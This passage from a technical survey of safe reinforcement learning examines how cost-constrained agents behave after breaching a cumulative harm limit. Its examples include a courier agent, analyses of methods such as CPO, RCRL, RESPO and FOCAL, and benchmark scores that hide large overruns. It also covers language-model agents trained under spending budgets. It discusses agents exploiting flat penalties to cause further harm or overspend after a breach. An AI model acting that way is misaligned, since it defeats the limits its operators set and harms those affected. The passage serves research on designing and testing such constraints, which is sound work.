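Brahmanage and Kumar solve this with a soft budget, which changes with the agent's luck. Let $V_C^*(s')$ be the least expected future cost from the next state $s'$. Leaving out discounting, the new budget is

$$z' = V_C^*(s') + \big(z - Q_C^*(s,a)\big).$$

The part in brackets is the slack, the amount left over after subtracting the action's lowest expected cost. It can't be negative, because the agent took a permitted action. The new budget therefore always covers at least one action in the new state.

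At the yard, the slack is $2 - 1 = 1$. If the courier finds only the track, its budget rises to 6. If the other exit is open, its budget drops to 1. The average is $0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, the same as before the delivery, because the lower budget on days when the other exit is open offsets the higher budget on days when only the track is available.

After driving down the track, the courier is 3 units over its original limit, but its soft budget allows up to 1 more unit of expected damage. A rough route would add 5, so it has to take the careful one. The courier therefore still has a plan it can follow, and it still has to limit further damage. Under this rule, an agent that breaches its limit through bad luck keeps whatever slack it had and gains no freedom to do more harm.

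The rule keeps the average cost within the limit, but single episodes can exceed it. Each episode's starting budget is its least possible cost plus the same amount of slack. Suppose half the courier's days are hard, with 15 units of unavoidable damage, and half are easy, with none. The least possible average is 7.5, which leaves 2.5 units of slack under an average limit of 10. The courier therefore starts hard days with a budget of 17.5 and easy days with 2.5. It unavoidably exceeds 10 units on every hard day but still meets the limit on average.

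The soft budget can rule out some policies that would meet the average limit. In a small grid world where Brahmanage and Kumar could calculate the best policy, their method matched it when moves were certain and earned slightly less when moves were random.

### Inputs the policy never saw

Brahmanage and Kumar train their policy on recorded data, which contains no budgets. For each recorded step, they draw a budget at random between the action's lowest expected cost and a maximum. Training therefore never includes a budget too small for the recorded action. They rely on this restriction to keep the policy within the permitted actions and found they needed no extra penalty.

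The soft budget would stay within the range used in training if the calculated costs were exact, but the method estimates them, and an error can put the agent in a state where no action fits the budget. The version for deterministic environments subtracts costs exactly, but an unexpected cost can still make its budget negative.

A network given a negative budget will output an action anyway. It may keep choosing low-cost actions, but its training doesn't ensure this, and the budget can drift further from the values seen in training even if the agent does no more harm. The deterministic version divides the budget by the discount factor at every step. With a factor of 0.99, a budget of −2 becomes about −15 after 200 steps with no further cost.

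When no action fits the remaining budget, the agent could fall back on the one with the lowest expected future cost, since the cost estimates $Q_C^*$ don't depend on the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar mention following the most conservative policy in such states, but point out that even exact budget tracking would not guarantee the average limit. This fallback would still be a reasonable way to reduce further harm, even if it couldn't restore compliance.

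The method's average cost was within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, but individual episodes could still have exceeded it. On one navigation task, PointButton1, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a spread of ±2.10. If that spread is a standard deviation, at least one of the results behind it must have reached around six times the limit, because costs can't be negative. The averages don't show how the policy behaved after exceeding the limit.

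### A runtime controller with a negative budget

A controller can also check actions while a trained policy is running. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes one that spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps. At step $t$ of $T$, it permits an action only if its predicted cost is at most

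$$\tau_t = \frac{z_t}{T - t + \varepsilon}\; g .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $g$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that tightens the threshold in dense or changing traffic. If the policy's action fails the test, the controller replaces it with a fallback action.

A fresh courier has a threshold of about 1 unit for its first delivery, so the controller blocks rough routes until near the end of the day. The budget can become negative, which breaches the limit, only if a prediction is wrong or the courier reaches a state with no permitted fallback. Otherwise, no step can use more than the remaining budget.

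Suppose the courier has breached its limit, leaving a budget of −2 with ten deliveries left. Its threshold is then about −0.2. Since no cost is below zero, even a route with no expected damage fails the test. The controller rejects every action the policy proposes for the rest of the day, so the fallback chooses every action instead.

In Tomashevskiy's experiments, the fallback is the action with the lowest predicted risk of getting too close to other vehicles. A courier with a similar fallback would drive carefully after its breach, which is the opposite of post-breach indifference. But if staying parked is as safe as making a careful delivery, the courier has no reason to deliver anything. The fallback also accounts for only the current step, so the courier might avoid one unit of damage now and cause five on the next.

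With a budget of exactly zero, a careful route passes the test and the trained policy stays in control, but with a budget of −0.01 the policy loses control permanently. Tomashevskiy's general description also allows the controller to pick its fallback from the actions that pass the test, but after a breach none do, so a programmer would have to decide what happens then. The formal guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that some fallback always meets the threshold.

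Across four simulated driving tasks, the controller reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007 without changing the trained policy. But Tomashevskiy doesn't report how often the budget ran out, so we can't tell from these results how well the fallback performs after a breach. The figures also need some caution because in two of the merging tests, the collision rate and the separate measure of proximity risk are identical, including their spreads.

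### CPO's recovery step

In each training update, CPO, introduced in 2017, normally looks for the most rewarding policy that is close to the current one and meets the average-cost limit. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no nearby policy meets it, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the average cost.

Suppose the courier takes the rough route half the time, which causes 25 units of damage on an average day, and each update can change that share by at most 10 percentage points. CPO needs two recovery steps to bring the share down to 30%. The next update can reach 20%, which meets the limit of 10 units, so reward affects that update again.

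These steps change the policy between batches of episodes, so they don't respond to a breach during an episode. A courier that reaches 12 units at noon keeps taking the rough route as often as its current policy specifies, even if the next update will be a recovery step. And if the policy's average is within the limit, one very bad day doesn't trigger a recovery step.

If the operator retrained the courier with a limit of −2, no policy could comply, and CPO would keep taking recovery steps until the courier always drove carefully. A Lagrange multiplier that rises without end has much the same effect.

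### A multiplier for each state

Feasible Actor-Critic (2021) learns a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state, so the agent's goal can change within an episode. A neural network computes the multiplier, which lets the method work when there are too many states to list. In states where the agent can meet the limit, $\lambda(s)$ should settle at a finite value. In states where it can't, $\lambda(s)$ rises to a cap, and reward has little influence on the policy.

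This helps the courier only if the state includes the remaining budget. Otherwise, the multiplier is the same at 12 units of damage as at zero. The limit also has to shrink as the courier causes damage, because a fixed limit of 10 on future damage from every state would let a courier that has already caused 12 units cause 10 more. With the remaining budget as the limit, $\lambda$ would climb to its cap whenever the budget was negative, and the courier would drive carefully as long as the cap was above 0.2.

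In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested Feasible Actor-Critic with a cost limit of zero. The algorithm was generally too cautious and gave up reward to keep violations low.

### Minimising the worst violation

Reachability Constrained RL (RCRL) changes the goal explicitly. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a function $h(s)$ that is positive when a state violates a constraint, with larger values for worse violations. The worst violation that policy $\pi$ will cause from state $s$ is

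$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t}\, h(s_t).$$

A state is feasible if some policy keeps $h$ at or below zero from then on. If the state is feasible, the agent maximises reward while avoiding all violations. Otherwise, it ignores reward and minimises $V_h$.

Any violation smaller than the worst one therefore adds no penalty. Suppose the courier has already caused 12 units of damage and has ten deliveries left, and only a rough route leads to the last address. The designer could define $h$ as the damage from each delivery or as the amount by which the running total exceeds 10.

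| | First nine careful | First nine rough |
|---|---|---|
| Reward still to come | 11 | 20 |
| Further damage | 5 | 50 |
| Worst single delivery | 5 | 5 |
| Final overrun | 7 | 52 |

If $h$ measures the damage from each delivery, the plans tie. The last delivery will cause 5 units whatever happens, so nine earlier deliveries that each cause 5 units don't raise the maximum. If the rough address came first, the courier would have a reason to drive carefully afterwards, because the unavoidable damage would no longer be ahead of it.

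If $h$ measures the overrun, the tie disappears. Yu and colleagues describe this option for limits on a total, setting $h$ to the negative of the remaining budget. When costs can't be negative, the overrun is largest at the end of the episode, so the worst violation includes every unit of damage. RCRL then ranks the careful plan higher, and each further unit of cost still counts against a plan after the breach. When costs can be negative, as with refuelling, only the highest overrun counts, and smaller ones before it again add no penalty.

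Whether an RCRL agent is indifferent to further harm after a breach therefore depends on what the designer measures. Yu and colleagues' experiments use limits on individual states, such as a drone's altitude or a robot's distance from an obstacle, so they don't test the version of RCRL for cumulative budgets.

The courier's two plans would tie, but the training algorithm gives later violations slightly less weight, which favours the careful plan. With a discount factor of 0.99, the worst-violation scores are 4.52 for the careful plan and 4.95 for the rough one, a small difference given that the rough plan does 45 more units of damage. But the algorithm also keeps reward in the objective and relies on a large multiplier in infeasible states to outweigh it. That multiplier would have to exceed roughly 20 before the courier drove carefully on all nine deliveries. If every unit of damage were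 penalised, it would only have to exceed 0.2.

RCRL also has to identify which states are infeasible. Yu and colleagues tested this on a simple system whose feasible states they could calculate numerically, and the learned set closely matched the true one. The theory assumes that the environment is deterministic. The method also causes more violations early in training because it learns near the boundary of the feasible set.

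### Minimising the sum of violations

Ganai and colleagues developed RESPO partly to fix RCRL's indifference to smaller violations. From an infeasible state, RESPO minimises the discounted sum of costs, so every violation counts:

$$V_C^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t h(s_t)\Big].$$

In RESPO, $h$ is zero in safe states and positive in violating ones. In the courier example with a rough last address, the careful plan scores 5 and the rough plan scores 50 if we ignore discounting.

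The sum also gives the agent a reason to escape from a bad situation. Suppose a robot is stuck in mud that causes 1 unit of damage per step, and the only way out is three steps over rocks, which cause 10 units per step. RCRL compares the worst violation on each path, 10 on the rocks and 1 in the mud, so the robot stays in the mud forever. RESPO compares the discounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying causes 100 units of damage and leaving causes 29.7, so the robot leaves.

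Ganai and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In a deterministic environment with no time limit, if some policy can reach the feasible set in a finite number of steps, RESPO's best policy also reaches it, as long as the discount factor is close enough to 1. This holds because the cost of getting back is finite, while the cost of never getting back keeps adding up. In the mud example, the discount factor must be above about 0.966. At 0.9, the robot stays because the discounted cost of staying is 10 and that of leaving is 27.1.

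It also matters that there is no time limit. If the robot had only 20 steps left, staying would cause 20 units of damage and leaving would cause 30, so staying would be less harmful.

Once a cumulative limit with non-negative costs has been broken, every later state is infeasible, so re-entry is impossible. The part of RESPO that helps with the courier is the sum, which still penalizes further damage. The designer has to choose the quantity $h$ that is added up. If $h$ is the damage from each delivery, each unit counts once, apart from discounting. If $h$ is the size of the overrun at each step, damage counts again at every later step. A rough route on the first of ten deliveries would then add 50 to the sum, while one on the last would add 5. The courier would drive carefully under either measure, but the second gives early damage much more weight than late damage.

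### Mixing reward and harm when outcomes are uncertain

In a random environment, most states carry some risk of a violation, so RESPO doesn't switch completely from one goal to the other. It learns an estimate $p(s)$ of the probability that the safest policy will eventually cause a violation. The training objective gives reward a weight of $1-p$ and cost a weight of $\lambda(1-p) + p$. Relative to reward, the price of one unit of cost is therefore

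$$\lambda + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This price rises without limit as a violation becomes more certain. Even with $\lambda = 0$, the courier would choose careful routes once $p$ was above one in six, because the price would then exceed 0.2. Once a violation has happened, $p$ is 1 and reward has no weight.

The method has to learn $p$ at the right speed. Ganai and colleagues found that learning it too fast made it track the risk of the current policy instead of the risk of the safest policy. When they learned it too slowly, the multiplier could grow very large before the estimate was ready. In both cases, the agent became too cautious and earned less reward.

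### What RESPO's experiments isolate

Ganai and colleagues compared the methods on PointButton, a simulated task in which a robot must reach particular buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, hazards and wrong buttons. RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but accumulated more than three times the violations. This fits the criticism that minimising the worst violation leaves smaller ones unpenalised, but the methods also differ in how they identify infeasible states and handle randomness.

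In an ablation, a test that changes one part of a method, Ganai and colleagues kept RESPO's estimate of feasibility but replaced the summed cost with the worst violation. The resulting agents had very high cumulative costs. This suggests that the choice of measure matters, but the replacement affected feasible states as well as infeasible ones, so the results don't show how much of the extra cost came from agents that could no longer avoid a violation. A Lagrangian method that used the summed cost with a limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward, so the sum alone didn't account for RESPO's performance.

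In another test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. They were supposed to avoid the walls, stay at least 0.5 metres apart and, less importantly, remain within 0.8 metres of each other to communicate. RESPO's drones avoided the walls throughout. They moved too far apart while one waited for the other, then came back within range. This kind of recovery is possible with a constraint on distance but not with a cumulative limit.

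### A 2026 method that still uses the worst violation

Later work hasn't uniformly adopted the summed objective. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, still minimise the worst future violation in infeasible states. Their method, FOCAL, learns from recorded data and follows an earlier method, FISOR, in using only two values for $h$:

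$$h(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the cost is zero} \\ 25 & \text{if the cost is positive.} \end{cases}$$

A crushed parcel and a wrecked van would both count as 25. The method estimates the hazard of an action by training a network towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big(h(s),\, V_h(s')\big).$$

If the agent is already in a violating state, $h(s)$ is 25. No future violation can be worse, so the target is 25 for every action, including those that would end the violation immediately. The hazard estimate therefore doesn't help the agent choose between actions until it happens to reach a safe state.

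Before a violation, the estimate does differ between actions, because the discount makes a later violation count slightly less. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unavoidable violation has a value of 24.74 if it is one step away and 24.48 if it is two steps away. The agent therefore prefers to postpone the violation, but has no reason to make it smaller or to prevent further ones.

In a violating state, FOCAL's behaviour depends mainly on its training data. One part of its objective rewards the policy for imitating recorded actions, even when every action has the same hazard. At run time, the policy also samples from a narrower range of typical actions in states it classifies as infeasible, then picks the candidate with the lowest estimated hazard. If the true hazards are equal, the estimates differ only because of errors. An agent might therefore recover well if it was trained on careful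 drivers, but not if it was trained on reckless ones.

The benchmark results don't show how serious this problem is. Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on every task. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where the limit was 10, the cost averaged about 4 per episode, so the agents did enter violating states, but the averages don't separate the cost of entering those states from the cost of staying in them.

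FOCAL doesn't track a cumulative budget. If a designer added one and marked every state after a breach as a violation, $h$ would be 25 for the rest of the episode. Every plan would then have the same hazard, a tie like the one Sauté RL's constant produces.

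## What simulated safety benchmarks show and what they hide

Researchers usually judge a method for keeping an agent within a cost limit by its average cost on a standard set of simulated tasks. The episode normally continues after the agent exceeds the limit, so the simulations produce plenty of behaviour after a breach, but the usual scores don't separate it from the rest of the agent's behaviour.

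### The main benchmark suites

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 with three simulated robots and three tasks. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes it as one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym on newer physics software and added robots and tasks. In the Goal task, a robot drives to a target, which the simulator then moves. In Push, the robot moves a box to a series of targets, and in Button, it presses whichever button is lit. Robots incur a cost when they enter hazardous areas, hit pillars, displace fragile vases or collide with moving objects. In the Velocity tasks, robots earn more reward for running faster but incur a cost above a set speed.

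The usual cost limit is 25 per episode. In Tetteh and Fleming's version of the Velocity tasks, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and each step above the speed threshold adds a cost of 1, so an episode that ended at the breach would total at most 26. When Ji and colleagues trained PPO, a standard algorithm, on reward alone, its Ant and Humanoid robots averaged roughly 960, about 38 times the limit. They kept running after the breach and incurred nearly all their cost then.

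*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces DSRL, a suite with more than 75,000 recorded episodes for offline learning, in which an agent trains only on such recordings. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the cost limits that DSRL evaluations use.

| Part of DSRL | Tasks | Limits |
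|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | 20, 40 and 80 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 5 | 20, 40 and 80 |
| Bullet Safety Gym, with more kinds of robot and shorter episodes | 8 | 10, 20 and 40 |
| MetaDrive, a driving simulator | 9 | 10, 20 and 40 |

### What the standard score leaves out

Both suites score safety by dividing an agent's mean episode cost by its limit, and count the agent as safe if the result is below 1. Two agents with a limit of 25 can get the same score even if they behave very differently after breaching it.

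| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of its episodes | 10 in half, 30 in half | 10 in 98%, 510 in 2% |
| Mean cost | 20 | 20 |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Violation rate | 50% | 2% |
| Mean overrun | 5 | 485 |
| Excess cost | 2.5 | 9.7 |

Agent A often goes slightly over. Agent B seldom goes over, but when it does it causes twenty times its allowance. The score is the same because mean cost is the sum of two parts:

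$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(C, d)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - d)\big].$$

The first part is cost within the allowance, and the second is cost above it. Agent A has 17.5 within the allowance and 2.5 above it, while agent B has 10.3 and 9.7. Both total 20, so an agent can offset large overruns in some episodes by leaving its allowance unused in others.

DSRL's averaging can make an agent count as safe even when its mean cost exceeds one of its limits. Liu and colleagues average each score over three limits, three training runs and 20 evaluation episodes. If an agent has a mean cost of 30 under every limit, its scores for limits of 20, 40 and 80 are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. These average 0.875, so the agent counts as safe although its mean cost is 50% above the strictest limit.

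The mean cost is more informative when it is above the limit, because the average excess cost is then at least the difference between the two. Ji and colleagues tested eight algorithms designed to keep costs within a limit. On one of the tasks in which a car presses buttons, an algorithm called CUP had a mean cost of 137.5, which is 5.5 times the limit of 25, so its excess cost averaged at least 112.5. The mean cost was above the limit in more than half of the combinations of task and algorithm on the 20 navigation tasks, but in only 4 of the 48 combinations on the six Velocity tasks. The benchmark runs therefore contain a lot of behaviour after the limit was broken, which researchers could analyse.

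### Breach frequency and breach size in five environments

Kwon and colleagues measured how often agents exceeded their budgets and by how much. Their agents learn in context, adapting to a new task at test time by reading the record of their own earlier episodes while the network's weights stay fixed. The comparison includes Safe AD, which imitates the recorded histories of a scripted teacher; A-Lag, the same kind of model with an added multiplier that changes between episodes; and CDT, an earlier model that predicts actions from a target reward and a cost budget.

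In DarkRoom, the agent searches a small grid for a hidden goal among hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a robot can't sense the goal or the hazards until it reaches them. HalfCheetah and Ant are running robots with a hidden speed limit. Each cell below gives the violation rate, the mean overrun (the excess cost divided by the violation rate) and the excess cost.

| Environment and budget range | Safe AD | A-Lag | CDT |
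|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom, 1–15 | 22.9% / 2.6 / 0.60 | 18.0% / 2.2 / 0.39 | 10.8% / 4.0 / 0.43 |
| PointGoal, 10–50 | 13.9% / 30 / 4.20 | 13.7% / 28 / 3.88 | 19.5% / 44 / 8.5 |
| CarGoal, 10–50 | 20.7% / 28 / 5.84 | 16.4% / 24 / 3.99 | 27.0% / 35 / 9.5 |
| HalfCheetah, 0–15 | 12.3% / 20 / 2.46 | 15.8% / 13 / 1.99 | 23.9% / 85 / 20.2 |
| Ant, 0–15 | 35.6% / 6 / 2.17 | 18.4% / 12 / 2.23 | 36.4% / 111 / 40.5 |

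In Ant, A-Lag breaches the cost limit about half as often as Safe AD but exceeds it by about twice as much each time, so their excess costs are almost equal. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag breaches the limit more often than Safe AD but by less each time. Its mean cost is slightly lower, at 3.59 against 3.70, so anyone looking only at the mean would miss the extra breaches.

The sharpest contrast is between Safe AD and CDT in Ant. They breach the limit almost equally often, but CDT's mean overrun is 18 times as large. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so if each step above the speed limit adds a cost of 1, CDT's robot spends, on average, more than half of a breaching episode running too fast after using up its budget. CDT may overrun further because it receives its budget only once, at the start of its record, whereas Safe AD receives the remaining budget at every step. Kwon and colleagues' version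 of CDT differs from the original in this respect, so the result may not apply to the original.

In Ant, A-Lag's multiplier made violations less frequent but larger. With the same trained weights and the multiplier held at zero, the violation rate was 21.0% and the excess cost was 1.56, a mean overrun of about 7 per violation. Switching the multiplier on reduced the violation rate to 18.4% but raised the mean overrun to 12. Mean cost also rose, mostly because of one of the three training runs, so this could be a quirk of that run.

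### Training on different budgets

Kwon and colleagues also compared two sets of training data. In the "fixed-budget" set, every history starts from the largest budget. In the "dynamic-budget" set, each history has its own randomly chosen starting budget, which stays the same for all its episodes. The remaining budget falls during an episode in both sets.

The varied budgets helped most in DarkRoom, reducing the violation rate by 8.5 percentage points for Safe AD and 9.7 for A-Lag, and both methods earned more reward. Elsewhere the effect on safety was inconsistent. In PointGoal, both methods had higher costs with varied budgets. In Ant, Safe AD breached the limit more often in two of three training runs and less often in the third.

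Neither set includes a negative budget, because the counter stops at zero. But the teacher exceeds its budget in 5% to 33% of its episodes, depending on the environment and how well it drives, so the network is still trained on what the teacher does with no budget left. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the teacher leaves any ground with a known cost and then stands still. In HalfCheetah and Ant, it returns to the fastest speed it estimates to be free of cost. In DarkRoom, it keeps searching but tries a new move about every third step instead of every step.

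Safe AD learns by imitation to behave mostly carefully after a breach, although its training objective does not penalize cost. Its overruns are therefore weak evidence about agents that learn from a penalty. They could reflect imperfect imitation or hazards the robot could not detect.

### Continuation probabilities instead of a limit

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the cumulative limit with a continuation probability. Like Constraints as Terminations, their method reduces the value of present and future reward whenever a violation occurs. If $\alpha(s,a)$ is the chance of continuing after action $a$ in state $s$, the agent maximises

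$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, w_t\, r_t\right], \qquad w_t = \alpha(s_0, a_0)\,\alpha(s_1, a_1)\cdots\alpha(s_t, a_t).$$

The weight $w_t$ is the probability that the agent has "survived" every step so far. The simulator keeps running regardless, and only the weight on reward changes. A designer can also require a minimum survival probability at a randomly chosen step, but there is no budget $d$.

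In the hard version, $\alpha$ is 1 for a step without cost and 0 for a step with any cost. The first violation then removes all later reward from the episode's score, so every plan from there on ties. In the exponential version,

$$\alpha(s,a) = e^{-\lambda c(s,a)},$$

and the survival probability after a total cost of $G$ is $e^{-\lambda G}$. Each further unit of cost shrinks the remaining reward by the same proportion, whether $G$ is 3 or 300.

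In the courier example, with $\lambda = 0.05$ and no discounting, a rough delivery multiplies its own reward and all later reward by 0.78. The best plan for ten deliveries is to make the first eight carefully and the last two roughly, since by then there is little later reward to lose. A courier that starts the day with no damage ends it at 10 units. One that is already over its limit, at 12 units, follows the same plan and ends at 22, because its past damage scales the value of every plan equally. It still avoids most of the damage it could cause, but it is no more careful than the courier that started with none.

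Milosevic and colleagues prove that no $\alpha$ that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce a cumulative budget. If an agent can reach the same state with its budget either full or used up, the budget would permit a costly action in the first case and forbid it in the second, but $\alpha$ must be the same in both.

They also prove that average cost can be arbitrarily high for a given survival probability. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the value they use from halfway through training, 10 units of violation reduce the weight of later reward to about 0.0001. A total of 500 units therefore lowers the episode's score barely more than 10 would, much as under a flat penalty.

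This flatness needn't make the trained policy indifferent. The training algorithms estimate the value of each state as if the episode began there, with a survival probability of 1. Since the simulator continues after violations, the policy also trains in the states that follow them, where it still learns that another violation would reduce its future reward. The same applies to the hard version, although Milosevic and colleagues tested only the exponential one. Sauté RL differs because its state includes the remaining budget, so it learns the same constant value for every state after a breach.

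### Violation-depth profiles on eight tasks

On HalfCheetah, one of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks tested, an algorithm trained without the cost limit of 25 had a mean cost of 979. The two versions of the new method had mean costs of 1.6 and 0.2. Both versions failed on CarButton, with mean costs of 303 and 311 after a million training steps. After three million steps, one version had reduced its mean cost to 4, but its reward was negative.

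Milosevic and colleagues explain part of the difference between tasks with a violation-depth profile. If $G_t$ is the total cost up to step $t$, the profile is

$$\Omega_\pi(b) = \Pr_\pi(G_0 \ge b) + \gamma \Pr_\pi(G_1 \ge b) + \gamma^2 \Pr_\pi(G_2 \ge b) + \dots$$

This quantity measures how much time the agent spends with a cumulative cost of at least $b$, giving earlier steps more weight. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ converts it to a share of the total weighted time, and the area under the resulting curve is the discounted mean cost. If the curve is $e^{-b/\tau}$, it depends only on $\tau$, and the survival probability then determines the mean cost. An exponential curve was fitted to each task, and its value at $b = 25$ approximates the share of weighted time an agent spends past the usual limit.

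| Task | Share at $b = 0$ according to the fit | Fitted scale $\tau$ | Share of time at 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 81% | 96.5 | 62% |
| Ant | 77% | 51.6 | 47% |
| Hopper | 63% | 72.4 | 44% |
| CarButton | 21% | 37.7 | 11% |
| PointPush | 2.8% | 89.9 | 2% |
| PointGoal | 3.8% | 39.7 | 2% |
| RacecarCircle | 0.5% | 94.8 | 0.4% |
| Humanoid | 0.3% | 2.9 | Almost none |

The form $e^{-b/\tau}$ requires 100% in the first column, so HalfCheetah and Ant come closest. Milosevic and colleagues also count Hopper as a match in their table, but not in their text. With $\gamma = 0.99$, step 300 has about 5% of the weight of the first step, so these shares reflect little of the later part of an episode.

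These profiles come from agents trained without any limit, so the profiles can't show how an agent responds to a breach. The same calculation would be more informative for an agent trained to respect a limit of 25 units. If the agent stopped causing harm soon after passing 25, its profile would fall steeply just beyond that point, because few episodes would reach 30 or 40. If it carried on as before, the curve would continue smoothly.

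### Why a large overrun doesn't prove indifference

Episode totals alone can't show whether an agent has become indifferent to further harm. Suppose two robots pass a limit of 25 halfway through an episode and both finish at 65. One has driven into a field of hazards, and the shortest way out adds 40 to its total. The other has a clear route to its goal but takes a slightly shorter one through the same hazards. Their totals are the same, but only the second robot could have avoided the extra harm.

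Breaches also happen more often in difficult episodes. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the test layouts place hazards nearer the edges than the training layouts do, and the robot can't see the hazards. In HalfCheetah and Ant, Safe AD's costs drop sharply after the first episode of each series. The robot hasn't yet discovered the speed limit in that first episode, which could be enough to explain a large overrun.

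The mean overrun can rise without any episode getting worse. If half of Safe AD's breaches in Ant exceeded the budget by almost nothing and the other half by 12, their average would be 6. A method that prevented all the small breaches and none of the large ones would have A-Lag's figures, with half the violation rate, a mean overrun of 12 and the same excess cost. This can't fully explain the effect of A-Lag's multiplier on the same trained weights, because excess cost rose from 1.56 to 2.23, so some overruns must have grown or new ones appeared. But the multiplier stays constant during an episode, so the breach didn't change it.

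### A direct test

A better test would compare the same agent in the same situation with and without a breach. Most simulators can save a state and restart from it. An experimenter could save several hundred states from ordinary episodes, keeping only those from which the agent can finish without further cost, so that none of the later harm is unavoidable. For each state $s$ and remaining budget $z$, the quantity to measure is the expected cost over the next $h$ steps:

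$$K_h(s, z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} c_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\; z_0 = z\right].$$

For an agent that sees its budget, the experimenter would change only that input, say from 5 to −5, and use the same random numbers in both runs. If $K_{100}$ averages 2 with the positive budget and 9 with the negative one, the agent causes more harm because its input indicates that it is over its limit. Testing other values, such as 20, 0, −1 and −50, would show whether the change happens at the breach or only when the input is far from anything in training. Results for a budget just above zero need careful interpretation, since an agent may be cautious there only because it is about to breach.

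Changing the budget alone would give contradictory information to agents with a memory, such as Kwon and colleagues' networks, which also receive past costs as input. The experimenter would have to edit the recorded costs to match. A negative budget would also be a new kind of input for these networks.

If $K_h$ is the same on both sides of the limit, the agent could still be either careful or indifferent. An agent with a constant Lagrange multiplier, for example, doesn't react to the breach but avoids harm throughout. A second experiment would distinguish careful agents from indifferent ones by measuring how many extra steps an agent will take to avoid one unit of cost. The experimenter would place a hazard between the robot and its goal, with safe detours of different lengths, and set the budget to −5. An agent that accepts a 20-step detour to avoid one unit of cost still gives harm a lot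 of weight, while one that drives through the hazard to save a single step gives it almost none.

Researchers could start with DSRL, an existing dataset that records the cost of every step. They could find where each episode's total cost passes a given limit and compare the cost per step before and after, matching steps by the robot's position and surroundings. Most of the recordings come from algorithms whose policies normally depend only on the current state, so a breach can't influence them directly. Any remaining difference would be due to imperfect matching, and would show how large a difference to expect from an agent that ignores the breach.

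Kwon et al. and Milosevic et al. report neither of these experiments, and the main evaluations of Safety-Gymnasium and DSRL don't separate cost before a breach from cost after it. Sauté RL would be a good method to test first, because its agents observe the size of the overrun but aren't penalized for it. If a trained Sauté agent still took long detours with a budget of −5, its caution would have to come from what it learned before the breach.

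## Language-model agents trained under spending limits

A language-model agent works through a task over many turns, writing text or code and reading the results. Its operator can give it a spending limit and tell it in plain words how much of the budget remains. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares flat and growing penalties in this setting, using the same training pipeline, and measures how far the agents went over the limit. Two flat penalties led to comparatively small overruns, although a simple reading of the theory suggests that agents should overspend freely once further cost adds no penalty.

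### Ten rewards for the same tasks

Lamb and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, the agent handles requests by writing Python code that calls simulated apps, such as music or payment services. In BabyAI, it uses text commands to move around a grid and handle objects. The AppWorld limits applied to turns, calls to the apps, or tokens (the word fragments that the model generates). The BabyAI limits applied to turns. The researchers trained a separate agent for each combination of environment, resource and reward, and trained each agent under six different limits.

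The agent sees its limit at the start and its remaining budget after every turn. Once it exceeds the limit, it sees a remaining budget of zero and the size of the overrun. Under nine of the ten rewards, training episodes continue past the limit until the agent finishes or runs out of turns.

Let $R$ be 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. Let $e$ be its overrun as a share of the limit, so an agent that takes 15 steps with a limit of 10 has $e = 0.5$. The last column shows how far each reward falls, on average, below the best of the ten in the share of tasks solved within the limit.

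| Reward | Score of an episode over the limit | Does a larger overrun lower the score? | Average gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | None, because the episode stops at the limit | Cannot happen | 7.56 |
| Gate | $0$ | No | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | $-1$ | No | 6.00 |
| Rate | $R - \Lambda$ | No | 7.46 |
| Linear-Mag | $R - \tfrac12\min(1, e)$ | Up to twice the limit | 14.01 |
| Dual | $R - \Lambda - \tfrac12\min(1, e)$ | Up to twice the limit | 2.92 |
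| Linear-Cost | $R - \tfrac12\min(2, 1 + e)$ | Up to twice the limit | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R - \tanh(e)$ | Yes, by less and less | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | $R - \tfrac12(1 + \tanh(e))$ | Yes, by less and less | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | $R\,e^{-2e}$ (here the first $e$ is Euler's number) | Only if the agent solves the task | 4.32 |

Linear-Cost and Sigmoid also penalize spending within the limit, while the other rewards give $R$ to any episode that stays within it. Lamb and colleagues took Gate-Neg from the training of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, so flat penalties are used in practice to train large models.

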